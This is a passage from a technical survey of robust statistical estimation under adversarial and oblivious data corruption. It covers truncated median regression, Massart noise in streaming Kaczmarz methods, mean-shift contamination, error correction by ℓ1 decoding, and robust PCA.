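The reason is easiest to see with one covariate. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the adversary makes every corrupted response enormous. At any given x, the median response is at about the 56th percentile of the uncorrupted responses, which is 0.14σ above the true line. This shift is the same at every x, but the resulting error in the slope is the shift divided by x, so it is 0.14σ at x = 1 and only 0.047σ at x = 3. The adversary would like to corrupt more of the rows at x = 3, but the corruption rate must be the same at every x.

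The estimator discards every row with |x| below a threshold t and runs median regression on the rest. A higher threshold reduces the bias but leaves fewer rows. With about 100 rows left, the random error of the median is roughly as large as the bias. The last column below uses this figure to show how much data each threshold needs when ε = 0.1.

| Threshold t | Rows kept | Largest bias in the slope | Observations for 100 kept rows |
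|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.14σ | 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 22 | 0.070σ | 2,200 |
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 0.047σ | 37,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.035σ | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.028σ | 170 million |
| 6 | 1 in 510 million | 0.023σ | 51 billion |

Cutting the bias in half from 0.047σ takes more than a million times as much data.

Robust methods usually guard against large covariates. With one covariate, for example, median regression returns a weighted median of the slopes y/x, with weights |x|. If an adversary can plant 5% of the rows at x = 1,000, those rows have about 65 times the total weight of the genuine ones, and the estimate is whatever slope the adversary chose. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) therefore removes suspicious covariates before running Huber regression. Keeping only the largest covariates is unsafe unless the analyst can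 be sure that they are genuine.

### Many covariates

In high dimensions, keeping the longest covariate vectors doesn't help, because all the vectors have nearly the same length. A vector of 100 standard Gaussian covariates has a length of about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead apply the threshold separately in each direction, by modifying regression depth, a measure Rousseeuw and Hubert introduced in 1999.

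The *truncated regression depth* of a candidate b is the smallest fraction of rows, over all unit vectors u, that meet two conditions: |u·x| is at least t, and u·x and the residual do not have opposite signs. The estimator picks the candidate with the greatest depth. A row with |u·x| below t in one direction may reach t in another, so all the rows can contribute.

To see why this works, let p be the share of rows beyond t in any one direction:

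1. Without corruption, the true β has a depth of p/2, because its residuals are equally likely to be positive or negative.
2. Corruption changes the depth of any candidate by at most εp, because it affects only a fraction ε of the rows beyond t. Sampling error adds a change of order √(d/n).
3. A candidate at a small distance r from β has a depth lower by at least order p·rt/σ. In the direction of its error, its predictions are off by at least rt on every row beyond t, so more of the signs disagree.

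The winning candidate can't have lost more depth than corruption and sampling error can hide. Its distance from β is therefore of order

(σ/t)·(ε + √(d/n)/p).

Since p shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), t can grow only like the square root of a logarithm. The analyst doesn't need to know ε, because Lepski's method, a standard procedure, can choose t from the data.

No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Diakonikolas and colleagues consider exponentially many candidate vectors β of the same length. On any row where the candidates' predictions differ by less than about 2.5σε, the adversary can choose corrupted responses that make all the candidates look identical. Only rows with unusually large predictions help tell them apart. To get an error of σε/k, the analyst needs (d/ε²)·exp(k²) observations, up to constant factors in front and in the exponent.

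Halving the error therefore requires raising nε²/d to about its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. With 100 covariates and ε = 0.1, the formula for the rate (without constants) gives an error of 0.056σ for a million observations and 0.023σ for a trillion. An error of 0.01σ would take about 10⁴⁷ observations, compared with 1.2 million if the same fraction of errors were independent of the covariates. Consistency this slow has little practical value, though a modest improvement over the Huber contamination floor of 0.1σ might be useful.

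Heavier tails speed things up, because large covariates are more common. For covariates whose density in every direction is proportional to exp(−|s|^γ/2), the second term of the rate becomes

σε/(log(nε²/d + e))^(1/γ).

Gaussian covariates have γ = 2. With γ = 1, which gives the Laplace distribution, the error at a trillion observations falls from 0.023σ to about 0.005σ. Under Huber contamination, the tails of these distributions don't affect the rate, because the adversary can add large covariates itself.

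The advantage disappears if the covariates have no tail. When the only covariate equals 1 in every row, regression is just estimating a mean, and the adversary's shift of 0.14σ never shrinks. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* uses this kind of example to show that, for arbitrary bounded covariates, the typical prediction error can't fall below order σε.

### What fast algorithms can use

Maximizing the truncated depth is computationally infeasible when d is large. Plain median regression is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that its error for Gaussian covariates is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε) and gave evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better.

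An SQ algorithm with error k times smaller than σε needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that they correspond to at least d^(ck²) observations, for some constant c. A lower bound for low-degree polynomials gives a sample size of the same form. It holds even when the degree is a small power of d, and polynomials of that degree are used as a proxy for algorithms far slower than polynomial time. If the unspecified constants are 1, then for d = 100, ε = 0.1 and k = 3, an algorithm with unlimited computing time needs about 80 million observations, while the bound for fast algorithms is 10¹⁸.

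In the hard example, β points in an unknown direction v. Among genuine rows with a large positive response, the average of v·x is also positive, which would reveal v. To hide v, the adversary gives such responses more often to corrupted rows where v·x is negative, until the average is zero. It then adjusts the averages of (v·x)², (v·x)³ and so on in the same way, at every value of the response, without altering any covariates. With a budget of ε, it can match about k² of these moments to those of a standard Gaussian. A simple average can detect v only through a higher moment, and in high dimensions there are too many directions to test.

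This bound looks like stronger evidence than the SQ bound for regression with noiseless inliers, because the genuine responses here contain Gaussian noise, which leaves no exact equations for lattice reduction to use. The gap is also larger than any polynomial in d, whereas earlier papers on oblivious response corruption found gaps that were at most quadratic. But the bound concerns large d. With one covariate, truncated median regression is as easy to compute as ordinary median regression.

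Median regression can also do much worse when the covariates aren't Gaussian. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* constructs a covariate distribution for which every estimator that minimizes a convex loss, including the absolute and Huber losses, has a mean squared prediction error of at least order ε³Rσ, where R is the largest size of a true prediction. If ε = 0.1, σ = 1 and R = 10,000, this is 10, while the unavoidable error is of order ε²σ² = 0.01. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that alternates between least squares and reweighting the rows, and a more elaborate one for high contamination rates. Together they cover any ε below one half, and with enough data their error is close to the unavoidable error for any R.

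### When the adversary also chooses the rows

If the contamination rate may vary with the covariates, the adversary can focus on the informative rows. With ε = 0.05, it can corrupt every response where |x| is above 1.96. Truncated median regression with t = 2 then uses only corrupted rows, so its error is unbounded. The error of ordinary median regression stays bounded under this attack because those rows have only about 15% of the total weight.

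However, no estimator can be consistent. As with the lines y = 0.1x and y = −0.1x, the adversary can hide a difference in slope of order σε at any sample size by corrupting more responses where the two lines are farther apart.

Chinot's flawed 2020 proof, which claimed the same lower bound for a constant corruption rate, also puts more corruption where |x| is large. It does so by adding corrupted rows, which changes the covariates. Diakonikolas and colleagues' valid proof for a variable corruption rate also fills a gap in a 2019 paper by Dalalyan and Thompson. In that paper, the adversary may corrupt any εn responses after seeing all the data, but the lower bound used to support the optimality of the paper's error rate is for Huber contamination, where the adversary may also change covariates.

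The choice of rows can matter far more when few rows carry information about the slope. In an example from *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, the covariate is 1 in a fraction ε of the rows and 0 in the rest, and the slope is either R or −R. An adversary who chooses the rows can corrupt every response that depends on the slope, so the analyst can't tell whether it is R or −R. If the corrupted rows are chosen at random, most of the informative responses remain genuine.

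### Confidence intervals

Dependence on the covariates can also invalidate a confidence interval. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, assume independent additive noise and construct an interval for one coefficient without knowing ε. With a single covariate and σ = 1, their 95% interval contains every slope b that satisfies

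|Σ tanh(xᵢb − yᵢ)·xᵢ| ≤ 2.9·√(Σ xᵢ²).

The function tanh is smooth and bounded between −1 and 1, so a huge error has little more influence than a moderate one. At the true slope, the terms of the sum are as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. The interval's length is of order 1/((1 − ε)√n), which is the best possible rate even for an analyst who knows ε. This is surprising because ε can't be determined from the data.

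Now suppose that 5% of the responses have huge errors with the same sign as x. Their terms no longer cancel, and the sum at the true slope has a magnitude of about 0.04n. The limit on the right is about 2.9√n, so beyond roughly 5,000 observations the interval usually excludes the true slope. A wider interval could allow for the bias, but the analyst would need an upper limit on ε from some other source.

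### Streaming linear systems

If the genuine responses have no noise, σ and the floor are both zero, so exact recovery is possible even when errors depend on the covariates. *Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise* (Battaglia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this dependence worsens the performance of one fast algorithm. Under *Massart noise*, each row is selected for corruption with probability ε, and the adversary then chooses the error knowing the covariates, β and the algorithm's current estimate. Under the paper's oblivious model, the errors are independent of everything else.

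The basic Kaczmarz method takes one row at a time and moves the estimate the shortest distance that makes it fit that row exactly. A single corrupted row could therefore move the estimate far from the true solution. To prevent this, the quantile version first draws a batch of comparison rows and skips the update if the new row's residual is larger than a chosen quantile of the batch's residuals.

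An adversary who sees the row can exploit this test. Let h be the error in the current estimate's prediction for the row, and let T be the largest residual that passes. The adversary sets the response so that the residual has size T and the opposite sign from h. The row passes, and the update moves the estimate away from β. If the covariate vector has length 1, the squared distance to β grows by T² + 2T|h|. An error chosen without seeing the row often fails the test or moves the estimate toward β.

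The table shows the proven guarantees, each at the best quantile for that type of error.

| Type of error | Corrupted fraction with guaranteed convergence |
|---|---|
| Massart | up to 6.9% |
| Oblivious | up to 32% |
| Oblivious and Gaussian | up to 39.7% |

With 1% corruption and 20,000 updates, the guarantee requires 25 comparison rows per update under Massart noise and 13 under oblivious noise. In simulations with 100 covariates, the algorithm began to succeed reliably near the predicted number of rows under Massart noise. Under oblivious noise, the clearest improvement came at only five rows.

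The algorithm can tolerate at least these percentages, and part of the gap between 6.9% and 32% comes from the proofs. The Massart proof assumes a low threshold when counting progress from good rows and a high one when counting damage from bad rows. The oblivious proof uses the same threshold for both.

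## Can a mean be estimated when most observations are corrupted obliviously?

A mean can survive the corruption of most observations only if the noise meets some further condition. The task is to recover a single number μ from observations

yᵢ = μ + ηᵢ.

Estimating a mean is regression with an intercept as the only covariate. Any error is independent of a constant, so all corruption is design-oblivious. However, there are no covariates with random signs to cancel the errors.

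Suppose ten thermometers hang in the same tank. Four read 20 degrees, six read 25, and the analyst knows only that at least four are right. The tank may be at 20 degrees with six thermometers reading 5 too high, or at 25 degrees with four reading 5 too low. As with two equally good regression lines, more data would not show which is correct. An adversary could also put the two clusters any distance apart.

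### Symmetric noise and the median

The second cluster no longer makes the true temperature ambiguous if each error has a distribution symmetric around zero. If the tank is at 20 degrees, there will then be about as many readings of 15 as of 25. With 30% of readings at 15, 40% at 20 and 30% at 25, most are wrong, but 20 is the only center of symmetry, and it is also the median.

The median's accuracy follows from the same count as for the median of ratios, except that the coin tosses now come from the noise instead of the covariates. Suppose the errors are independent and symmetric, and a fraction α of them are inliers spread evenly between −1 and 1. The imbalance is again about √n/2, and the inliers supply αn/2 observations per unit of distance near μ, so the median misses μ by about

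(√n/2) / (αn/2) = 1/(α√n).

With a million observations and 1% inliers, that is 0.1.

The count also shows why n must exceed 1/α². There are only about αn/2 inliers on each side of μ, and the typical imbalance, √n/2, is larger than that when n is below 1/α². With α = 0.01 and 2,500 observations, each side has about 12 inliers and the typical imbalance is 25. More often than not, the median then falls among the corrupted observations, which may be anywhere. No estimator can avoid this requirement, because the permitted errors again include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of order 1/α.

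The calculation assumed that some inliers lie close to μ, not merely within 1 of it. d'Orsi and colleagues state this as a smoothing condition, which requires that for every t between 0 and 1, an error is at most t in size with probability at least a constant times αt. Under this condition, the probability that the median misses μ by more than t falls exponentially in α²t²n, and the errors need not all have the same distribution. If the condition fails, for example because the inlier errors are all +1 or −1, the remedy is again to add standard Gaussian noise to every observation. In this example, the median's error is then at most about 2/(α√n).

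Symmetry is a demanding assumption when inliers are rare. If α = 0.1 and 51% of the corrupted errors are positive instead of half, the median is 0.18 too high however large the sample. At 56%, more than half of all observations are corrupted upward, and the adversary can move the median arbitrarily far. With 1% inliers, the adversary can do this at 51%.

The errors must also be independent of one another. d'Orsi and colleagues give an example in which a single coin toss decides the sign of every error, and the sizes are uniform between 0 and 1. Each error is symmetric on its own, but observations spread evenly between 0 and 1 fit both μ = 0 with positive errors and μ = 1 with negative errors. A calibration fault shared by all the instruments would have this effect.

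In d dimensions, the analyst can take the median of each coordinate, which gives a total error of about √d/(α√n). Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel (2023), in *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions*, note that this works, after the analyst adds a little noise, if every coordinate is symmetric and has some probability near its center. The tails can be so heavy that the mean does not exist, as with the Cauchy distribution.

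They study what happens when an adaptive adversary also replaces a small fraction ε of such data. The adversary can move each coordinate's median by order ε, or √d·ε in total. Their polynomial-time algorithm reduces this error to order ε√log(1/ε), the best known guarantee for fast algorithms on Gaussian data. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two errors are roughly 0.1 and 0.02. The algorithm needs a stronger assumption than symmetry, such as that the signs of the coordinates are independent of each other and of the coordinates' sizes.

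### Observations of unequal quality

The requirement that n exceed 1/α² can be relaxed if every observation is Gaussian with mean μ and only the variances differ. *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances* (Compton and Valiant, 2023) assumes that m of the n observations have variance at most 1. The others may have any variance, and the analyst doesn't know which are which.

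The median needs m to be at least about √n, which is equivalent to n > 1/α². Compton and Valiant's algorithm achieves a small error once m exceeds about n^(1/4). This doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose hard example has n equally poor observations, a few of which land near μ by chance. Here m observations are reliably good, so they form a cluster the analyst can look for.

The table gives errors for a million observations, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when the remaining observations are too spread out to be useful.

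| Good observations m | Median | Compton and Valiant | Variances known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | unbounded | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0046 | 0.0032 |

Picking the point with the most observations within some distance w is the obvious way to find a cluster, but it wastes information because a density is flat at its peak. If all n variances are 1, moving the candidate point by Δ changes the expected count by only about Δ²n, while chance changes it by about √(Δn). The method therefore can't detect a shift smaller than about n^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million observations.

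Compton and Valiant instead compare the number of observations just to the left of the candidate with the number just to the right. A shift of Δ changes this difference by about Δn, while chance changes it by about √n, so the smallest detectable shift falls to about 1/√n, or 0.001.

A candidate can also be balanced because it lies in a flat stretch of the density far from μ, so the algorithm also tests the points Δ to its left and right. If the candidate is near μ, the left point should have too many observations on its right, and the right point too many on its left, whereas in a flat stretch both points still look balanced. Every candidate that passes gives an interval of width 2Δ that very probably contains μ. The algorithm tries many values of w and Δ and intersects the intervals.

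Not knowing the variances matters much less in two dimensions than in one. When each observation is a point in the plane with the same variance in both coordinates, Compton and Valiant get within logarithmic factors of the error achievable by an analyst who knows all the variances but lacks the observation with the smallest variance. Earlier work needed the number of dimensions to grow with log n.

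### Noisy gradients without symmetry

Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues (2024), in *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise*, drop the symmetry assumption. Their problem is to minimize a function f when the algorithm can only ask for its gradient at chosen points and gets noisy answers. Each answer is

gradient of f at x + ordinary noise + ξ,

where the ordinary noise has mean zero and total variance at most σ². The oblivious noise ξ is independent of both x and the ordinary noise. It equals zero with probability at least α and is otherwise unrestricted.

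Their example of why this is hard has no ordinary noise. Let f(x) = x², whose gradient is 2x, and let the oblivious noise ξ be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. A gradient query at x then returns 2x − 2, 2x or 2x + 2 with equal probability. The function (x − 1)² gives the same distribution of answers if ξ is 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and so does (x + 1)² if ξ is −4, −2 or 0. The minimum could therefore be at 0, 1 or −1, and querying other points doesn't help because the answers match at every x. An analyst who knew that ξ was symmetric about 0 would choose 0. Without that knowledge, the algorithm has to return a list, and the same kind of ambiguity arises whenever α is at most one half.

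Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this problem is essentially equivalent to *list-decodable mean estimation*, the counterpart of list-decodable regression for means. One direction reduces mean estimation to optimization in a single step. Given samples with unknown mean μ, one can answer each request for a gradient at x with x plus a fresh sample. These answers are valid noisy gradients of ½‖x + μ‖², which is minimized at −μ, so negating the optimizer's list of minima gives a list of means.

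For the other direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues make only one list of candidate gradients, at x = 0. At each later point the algorithm visits, they estimate the change in the gradient since x = 0 and add it to every candidate, so the list never grows. If the algorithm instead made a new list at every point, with ten candidates each time, it would have a million paths to follow after six steps.

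The change in the gradient between 0 and x can be estimated because subtracting an answer at 0 from an answer at x makes the oblivious noise symmetric. The noise terms in the two answers, ξ₁ and ξ₂, come from the same distribution, so ξ₁ − ξ₂ is symmetric around zero even if that distribution is skewed. It equals zero with probability at least α². Without ordinary noise, the median of many such differences between answers is exactly the change in the gradient.

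With ordinary noise, the median is only accurate to order σ/√α. The algorithm improves on this by lining up the two sets of answers, discarding everything outside a large interval, and comparing the means of what is left. It picks an interval with few observations near its ends, so ordinary noise moves few of them in or out.

The method needs a list of roughly (1/α)^(1/η²) candidates to find a point where the gradient is at most about ησ. Ignoring constants, for α = 1/2 the list has 16 candidates at η = 1/2 and 65,536 at η = 1/4. Some exponential growth in 1/η is unavoidable when the analyst knows only the variance of the ordinary noise. If the corrupted fraction ε is a small enough constant, one candidate suffices, but its error is then of order σ√ε.

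### Outliers that are shifted copies

An analyst who knows the exact shape of the ordinary noise can do much better, provided that outliers are a minority. Under *mean-shift contamination*, every observation has the form

x = m + z.

Each observation is a center m plus noise z drawn from a known distribution D. The center equals μ with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the adversary chooses it. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) calls a version with a fixed number of outliers *noise-oblivious*, because the adversary picks the centers before the noise is added. One motivation is large-scale hypothesis testing, where most test statistics share an unknown center and a few are shifted away from it.

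The mean can be estimated consistently here even if ε stays constant. Under Huber contamination, the adversary can hide a difference of order ε in a Gaussian mean by carefully choosing the outliers' distribution. Here the adversary can't produce that distribution, because the noise blurs the outliers exactly as it blurs the good data. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, describe the idea as deconvolution, in which an analyst with unlimited data could undo the blur and see a spike of height 1 − ε at μ.

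The tool for undoing it is the *characteristic function*, the average of e^(itx) over a distribution. For each observation x and frequency t, e^(itx) is the point on the unit circle at angle tx. If every observation equaled μ, the average would lie at angle tμ, from which the analyst could read off μ. For a sum of independent parts, the characteristic functions multiply, so

φₓ(t) = φ_m(t)·φ_D(t).

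The analyst estimates φₓ from the data and divides by the known φ_D. What remains is

φ_m(t) = (1 − ε)e^(itμ) + ε·q(t),

where q(t) is the outliers' contribution and has size at most 1. The outliers can turn the angle by at most arcsin(ε/(1 − ε)), which is about 0.11 radians for ε = 0.1. This limit is the same at every frequency, but the angle tμ grows with t. The resulting error in μ is therefore at most about 0.11 at t = 1 and 0.011 at t = 10. (An angle at t = 10 fits many values of μ, spaced 0.63 apart, and lower frequencies rule out the wrong ones.)

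Higher frequencies cost more data because φ_D shrinks. An average over n observations has a random error of about 1/√n, and dividing by φ_D(t) magnifies it. To get an error of δ in μ, the analyst needs a frequency of about t = ε/δ and a random error no larger than about ε after the division. This takes roughly

n = 1 / (ε·φ_D(t))²

observations. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, φ_D(t) is e^(−t²/2). For Laplace noise, whose density is a sharp peak with exponential tails on both sides, it is 2/(2 + t²). The table applies the formula with ε = 0.1.

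| Target error δ | Frequency t | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 900 | 5,500 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 18,000 | 7 trillion |
| 0.01 | 10 | 260,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |

Without outliers, an error of 0.01 would take about 10,000 observations. Consistency at constant ε is therefore mostly theoretical for Gaussian data, like the slow consistency of regression when corrupted responses depend on their covariates. The exact constants in the exponent are unknown, but *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds that both grow exponentially in (ε/δ)². For Laplace data, its upper bound is of order dε²/δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, and its lower bound is much smaller, so a better method might need less data.

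The mean is easier to estimate under Laplace noise than under Gaussian noise, because the Laplace distribution has a sharp peak that survives when the adversary mixes in shifted copies, while Gaussian noise smooths away all fine detail. The sharp edges of uniform noise between −1 and 1 help even more, and about 1/δ observations are enough when ε is constant. Heavy tails alone are not an obstacle, since Kalavasis and colleagues point to a distribution with infinite variance whose characteristic function shrinks slowly.

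For some distributions, consistent estimation is impossible. If the density is proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², the characteristic function is zero beyond a certain frequency, so the data contain no information about higher frequencies. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the adversary can then hide a small enough shift at any sample size.

In high dimensions, the simplest approach is to estimate μ along exponentially many directions and combine the answers. The 2025 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues was the first for Gaussian data to avoid this. It centers the data with a rough robust estimate, then repeatedly shrinks the space it has to search. Each time, it computes a matrix of second moments, giving distant points exponentially small weights so that distant outliers can't dominate the matrix. Any direction in which the rough estimate is still noticeably wrong produces a large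 eigenvalue in this matrix, and the algorithm keeps only the span of such directions. Once about 1/δ² dimensions remain, searching through directions is feasible. The algorithm tolerates up to 49% outliers and needs d/δ² + 2^(O(1/δ²)) observations, up to lower-order factors, so the exponential term doesn't multiply d.

Kalavasis and colleagues treat the adjusted characteristic function as a signal with one strong frequency, μ, plus interference of size at most ε. They then apply an algorithm for finding a few frequencies in a noisy signal. For Laplace data in any dimension, it recovers μ in polynomial time if ε is below some constant. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, it needs a number of samples exponential in d/δ².

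All these methods divide by φ_D, so the analyst has to know the noise distribution. The median doesn't require this and works with far fewer inliers, but a minority of outliers that fall mostly on one side biases it, however large the sample. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to extend their approach to noise with unknown covariance, although results exist for one-dimensional Gaussian data with unknown variance.

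### Data that go missing

Under *realizable contamination*, the adversary can only remove observations. An observation with value x goes missing with a probability that may depend on x but is at most ε. For instance, people with severe symptoms might skip a questionnaire more often than others. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) studies this model for Gaussian data of variance 1, where consistency is possible for every ε below 1, even if most observations are missing. The density of what remains at each x is between 1 − ε and 1 times the original. Two Gaussian densities whose means differ by δ have a ratio that grows exponentially with distance from the center, so the adversary can hide the difference only up to a distance of about B = log(1/(1 − ε))/δ. The analyst has to rely on the rare observations beyond that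 distance, and therefore needs about d/(δ²(1 − ε)) observations plus a number of order exp(B²), up to a constant in the exponent. The sample size is also exponential under mean-shift contamination, but in the Gaussian case a polynomial-time algorithm nearly achieves the best possible sample size. Under realizable contamination, an SQ lower bound suggests that fast algorithms need about d^(B²) observations, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. If half the data are missing, δ = 0.2 and d = 100, then B² is about 12. Taking the unspecified constants as 1, the exponential term is about 160,000 observations with unlimited computing time, compared with 10²⁴ for a fast algorithm.

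## Why can sparse signals and low-rank matrices survive dense errors in random positions?

When the inliers have no noise, an estimator can recover β exactly, sometimes even if β has more entries than there are observations, provided nearly all its entries are zero. Similar methods can repair a large table of numbers in which most entries are wrong. These results make different assumptions about where the errors fall and which signs they have.

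### Error correction as a search for a sparse vector

*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candès and Tao, 2004) treats regression as decoding a message. The sender multiplies a message β of d numbers by a known n × d matrix X, with n larger than d, and transmits the n results. Some of them arrive with errors of any size, so the receiver sees y = Xβ + e, where most entries of e are zero. The receiver estimates β by solving a linear program to find the b that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of y − Xb.

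This is equivalent to a problem in *compressed sensing*, which recovers a *sparse* vector (one with few nonzero entries) from fewer measurements than it has entries. Take a matrix F whose n − d rows cancel X, so that FX = 0. Multiplying the data by F removes the message:

Fy = FXβ + Fe = Fe.

The error vectors consistent with Fe are exactly those of the form e − Xh, which are the residuals of the candidates b = β + h. Finding the error vector with the smallest sum of absolute values is therefore the same as minimizing the sum of absolute residuals.

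For example, suppose x runs from 1 to 5, the true slope is 2 and the last response is corrupted from 10 to 100. The combinations 2y₁ − y₂, 3y₁ − y₃ and 4y₁ − y₄ are all zero, but 5y₁ − y₅ is −90. One explanation is a single error of 90 in the last response. Another is a slope of 20 with errors of −18, −36, −54 and −72 in the first four. The absolute errors add up to 90 in the first explanation and 180 in the second, so the method returns the first and recovers the slope exactly.

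Changing the slope from its true value by h adds (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)|h| = 10|h| to the total error in the clean rows and reduces the error in the corrupted row by at most 5|h|. An adversary who corrupts the rows with x = 4 and x = 5 can make the reduction 9|h|, while the clean rows add only 6|h|. Minimizing the absolute loss then gives a false slope, even though three of the five rows are clean.

With Gaussian covariates, an adversary who sees the design does the most damage by corrupting the rows that are largest in some direction. The 23.9% of rows more than 1.18 standard deviations from zero in that direction account for half of the total absolute size. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) prove in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding* that 23.9% is the threshold when n is a large enough multiple of d. Minimizing the absolute loss recovers every β from every possible set of errors on a smaller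 fraction of the rows, but an adversary who corrupts a larger fraction can make it fail. An exhaustive search for the vector that fits the most rows would tolerate any corrupted fraction below one half.

Candès and Tao's theorem guarantees recovery only up to about two errors in 10,000 when n = 2d, and about four in 10,000 when n = 4d. In their experiments, the method tolerated about 17% errors when n = 2d and about 34% when n = 4d. The 34% figure can't apply to worst-case errors, because it is above the 23.9% limit for them. A later paper, *Highly robust error correction by convex programming*, extends the guarantee to data that also contain small errors everywhere.

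### Fixing positions and signs in advance

Wang and colleagues also consider errors whose positions and signs are fixed before the Gaussian design is drawn. The absolute loss can then tolerate any corrupted fraction below one, for the same reason that the slope term in the Huber-loss proof stays small. Moving from β to β + h adds |xᵢ·h| to the loss on each clean row and lowers it by at most sign(eᵢ)·(xᵢ·h) on each corrupted row. The signs of the errors are independent of the covariates, so these reductions mostly cancel.

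With a million observations, ten covariates and 1% inliers, changing the true β by a vector h of length 1 adds about 8,000 to the loss on the clean rows and saves at most about 3,200 on the corrupted ones, so the true β has the lowest loss. By the same calculation, the method works once n exceeds about 1.6d/α², which is the order that the known fast algorithms need for noiseless inliers.

This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the errors. If an adversary fixed the positions and signs before seeing the design and chose the sizes afterward, the method would still recover β. Exact recovery therefore requires somewhat less than full obliviousness to the design.

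This is a special property of the absolute loss. Wang and colleagues also study losses that raise each absolute residual to a power p below one, which is closer to counting the nonzero residuals. These losses do better against an adversary who sees the design, with a threshold that approaches one half as p approaches zero. But if the adversary fixes only the positions and signs of the errors in advance, their threshold is two thirds instead of one. The adversary can then choose error sizes that make a false β fit about half of the corrupted rows exactly. On the other corrupted rows, it can make the errors so large that the loss is hardly different for the false β and the true one. The false β therefore has the lower total loss if half the corrupted fraction exceeds the clean fraction.

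### Faces with most pixels corrupted

Wright and Ma (2008), in *Dense Error Correction via ℓ1-Minimization*, started from a puzzle in face recognition. Each column of X is a photo of a known person, with one row per pixel. A new photo y should be a combination of the few columns that show the same person, so β is sparse. There may be more photos than pixels, in which case no useful F exists. The method instead looks for b and e together, by minimizing

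Σ|bⱼ| + Σ|eᵢ| subject to y = Xb + e.

The method recognized people almost perfectly with up to 60% of the pixels randomly corrupted. Standard theory did not predict this, because it assumes that the columns of X are nearly perpendicular, and here the columns are photos of faces, which are all very similar.

In Wright and Ma's model, every column is the same average face plus a small amount of independent Gaussian variation. The nonzero entries of β are positive, and their number grows more slowly than the number of pixels n. The positions and signs of the errors are uniformly random, but their sizes are arbitrary. If the variation between faces is small enough, the probability of exact recovery tends to one as n grows, for any corrupted fraction below one. The number of nonzero entries must be limited because the analyst needs at least one clean pixel for each.

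A rough calculation shows why more pixels help. Suppose a false explanation adds s times the average face, which has length 1 and entries of about 1/√n. This creates new errors on the αn clean pixels, with a total size of about αs√n. On the corrupted pixels the random signs cancel, so the total error falls by only about s, and smaller coefficients can give a further reduction of about s. With 10,000 pixels and 10% of them clean, the new errors add 10s, while the reductions total about 2s.

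If every corrupted pixel were too bright, reductions in error at some of them would not be offset by increases at others. The average face would act like the intercept in an ordinary regression, so corrupting a majority of the pixels could shift its coefficient.

In simulations with 500 pixels, 125 columns and 15 nonzero coefficients, Candès and Tao's method broke down at about 40% corruption, while the new method still worked beyond 60%. The tolerable fraction rose with the number of pixels when the number of nonzero coefficients was fixed or grew like √n, but stayed near 60% when that number was kept at 5% of n. Random pixel errors are a fairly easy test. A scarf covers one connected block of the face, and the theorem does not apply to errors of that kind.

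Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, replace the faces with n randomly chosen rows of a d × d orthogonal matrix A, such as a Fourier transform. The vector β has k nonzero entries with random signs, and the errors fall in random positions. The number of measurements must be at least

n ≥ C·μ²·k·(log d)²,

where μ is d times the largest squared entry of A and C is a constant. If every measurement mixes all the entries of β equally, μ is 1. If A is the identity matrix, μ is d, and a single error can destroy an entry of β because no other measurement contains it. With d = 1 million, k = 100 and μ = 1, the formula gives about 19,000 measurements (ignoring C). About 1,400 are enough if the corrupted fraction is at most of order 1/log d.

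### Splitting a matrix in two

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) approximates a table of numbers by a matrix of low *rank*. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row, as in a multiplication table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

If someone changes one entry in a 1,000-by-1,000 rank-one matrix with no zeros, the other entries are enough to find and correct the error. But if someone multiplies all of column 3 by five, the result is another rank-one matrix, and no method can recover the original column. This attack changes only 0.1% of the entries. Corrupting 90% of the entries in random positions would still leave about 100 uncorrupted ones in every row and column.

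A matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, study how to split an observed n × n matrix M into a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix of errors S. Ordinary PCA can't do this, because a single bad entry can move its answer arbitrarily far. Their method, *principal component pursuit*, minimizes

‖L‖* + λ·Σ|Sᵢⱼ| subject to L + S = M.

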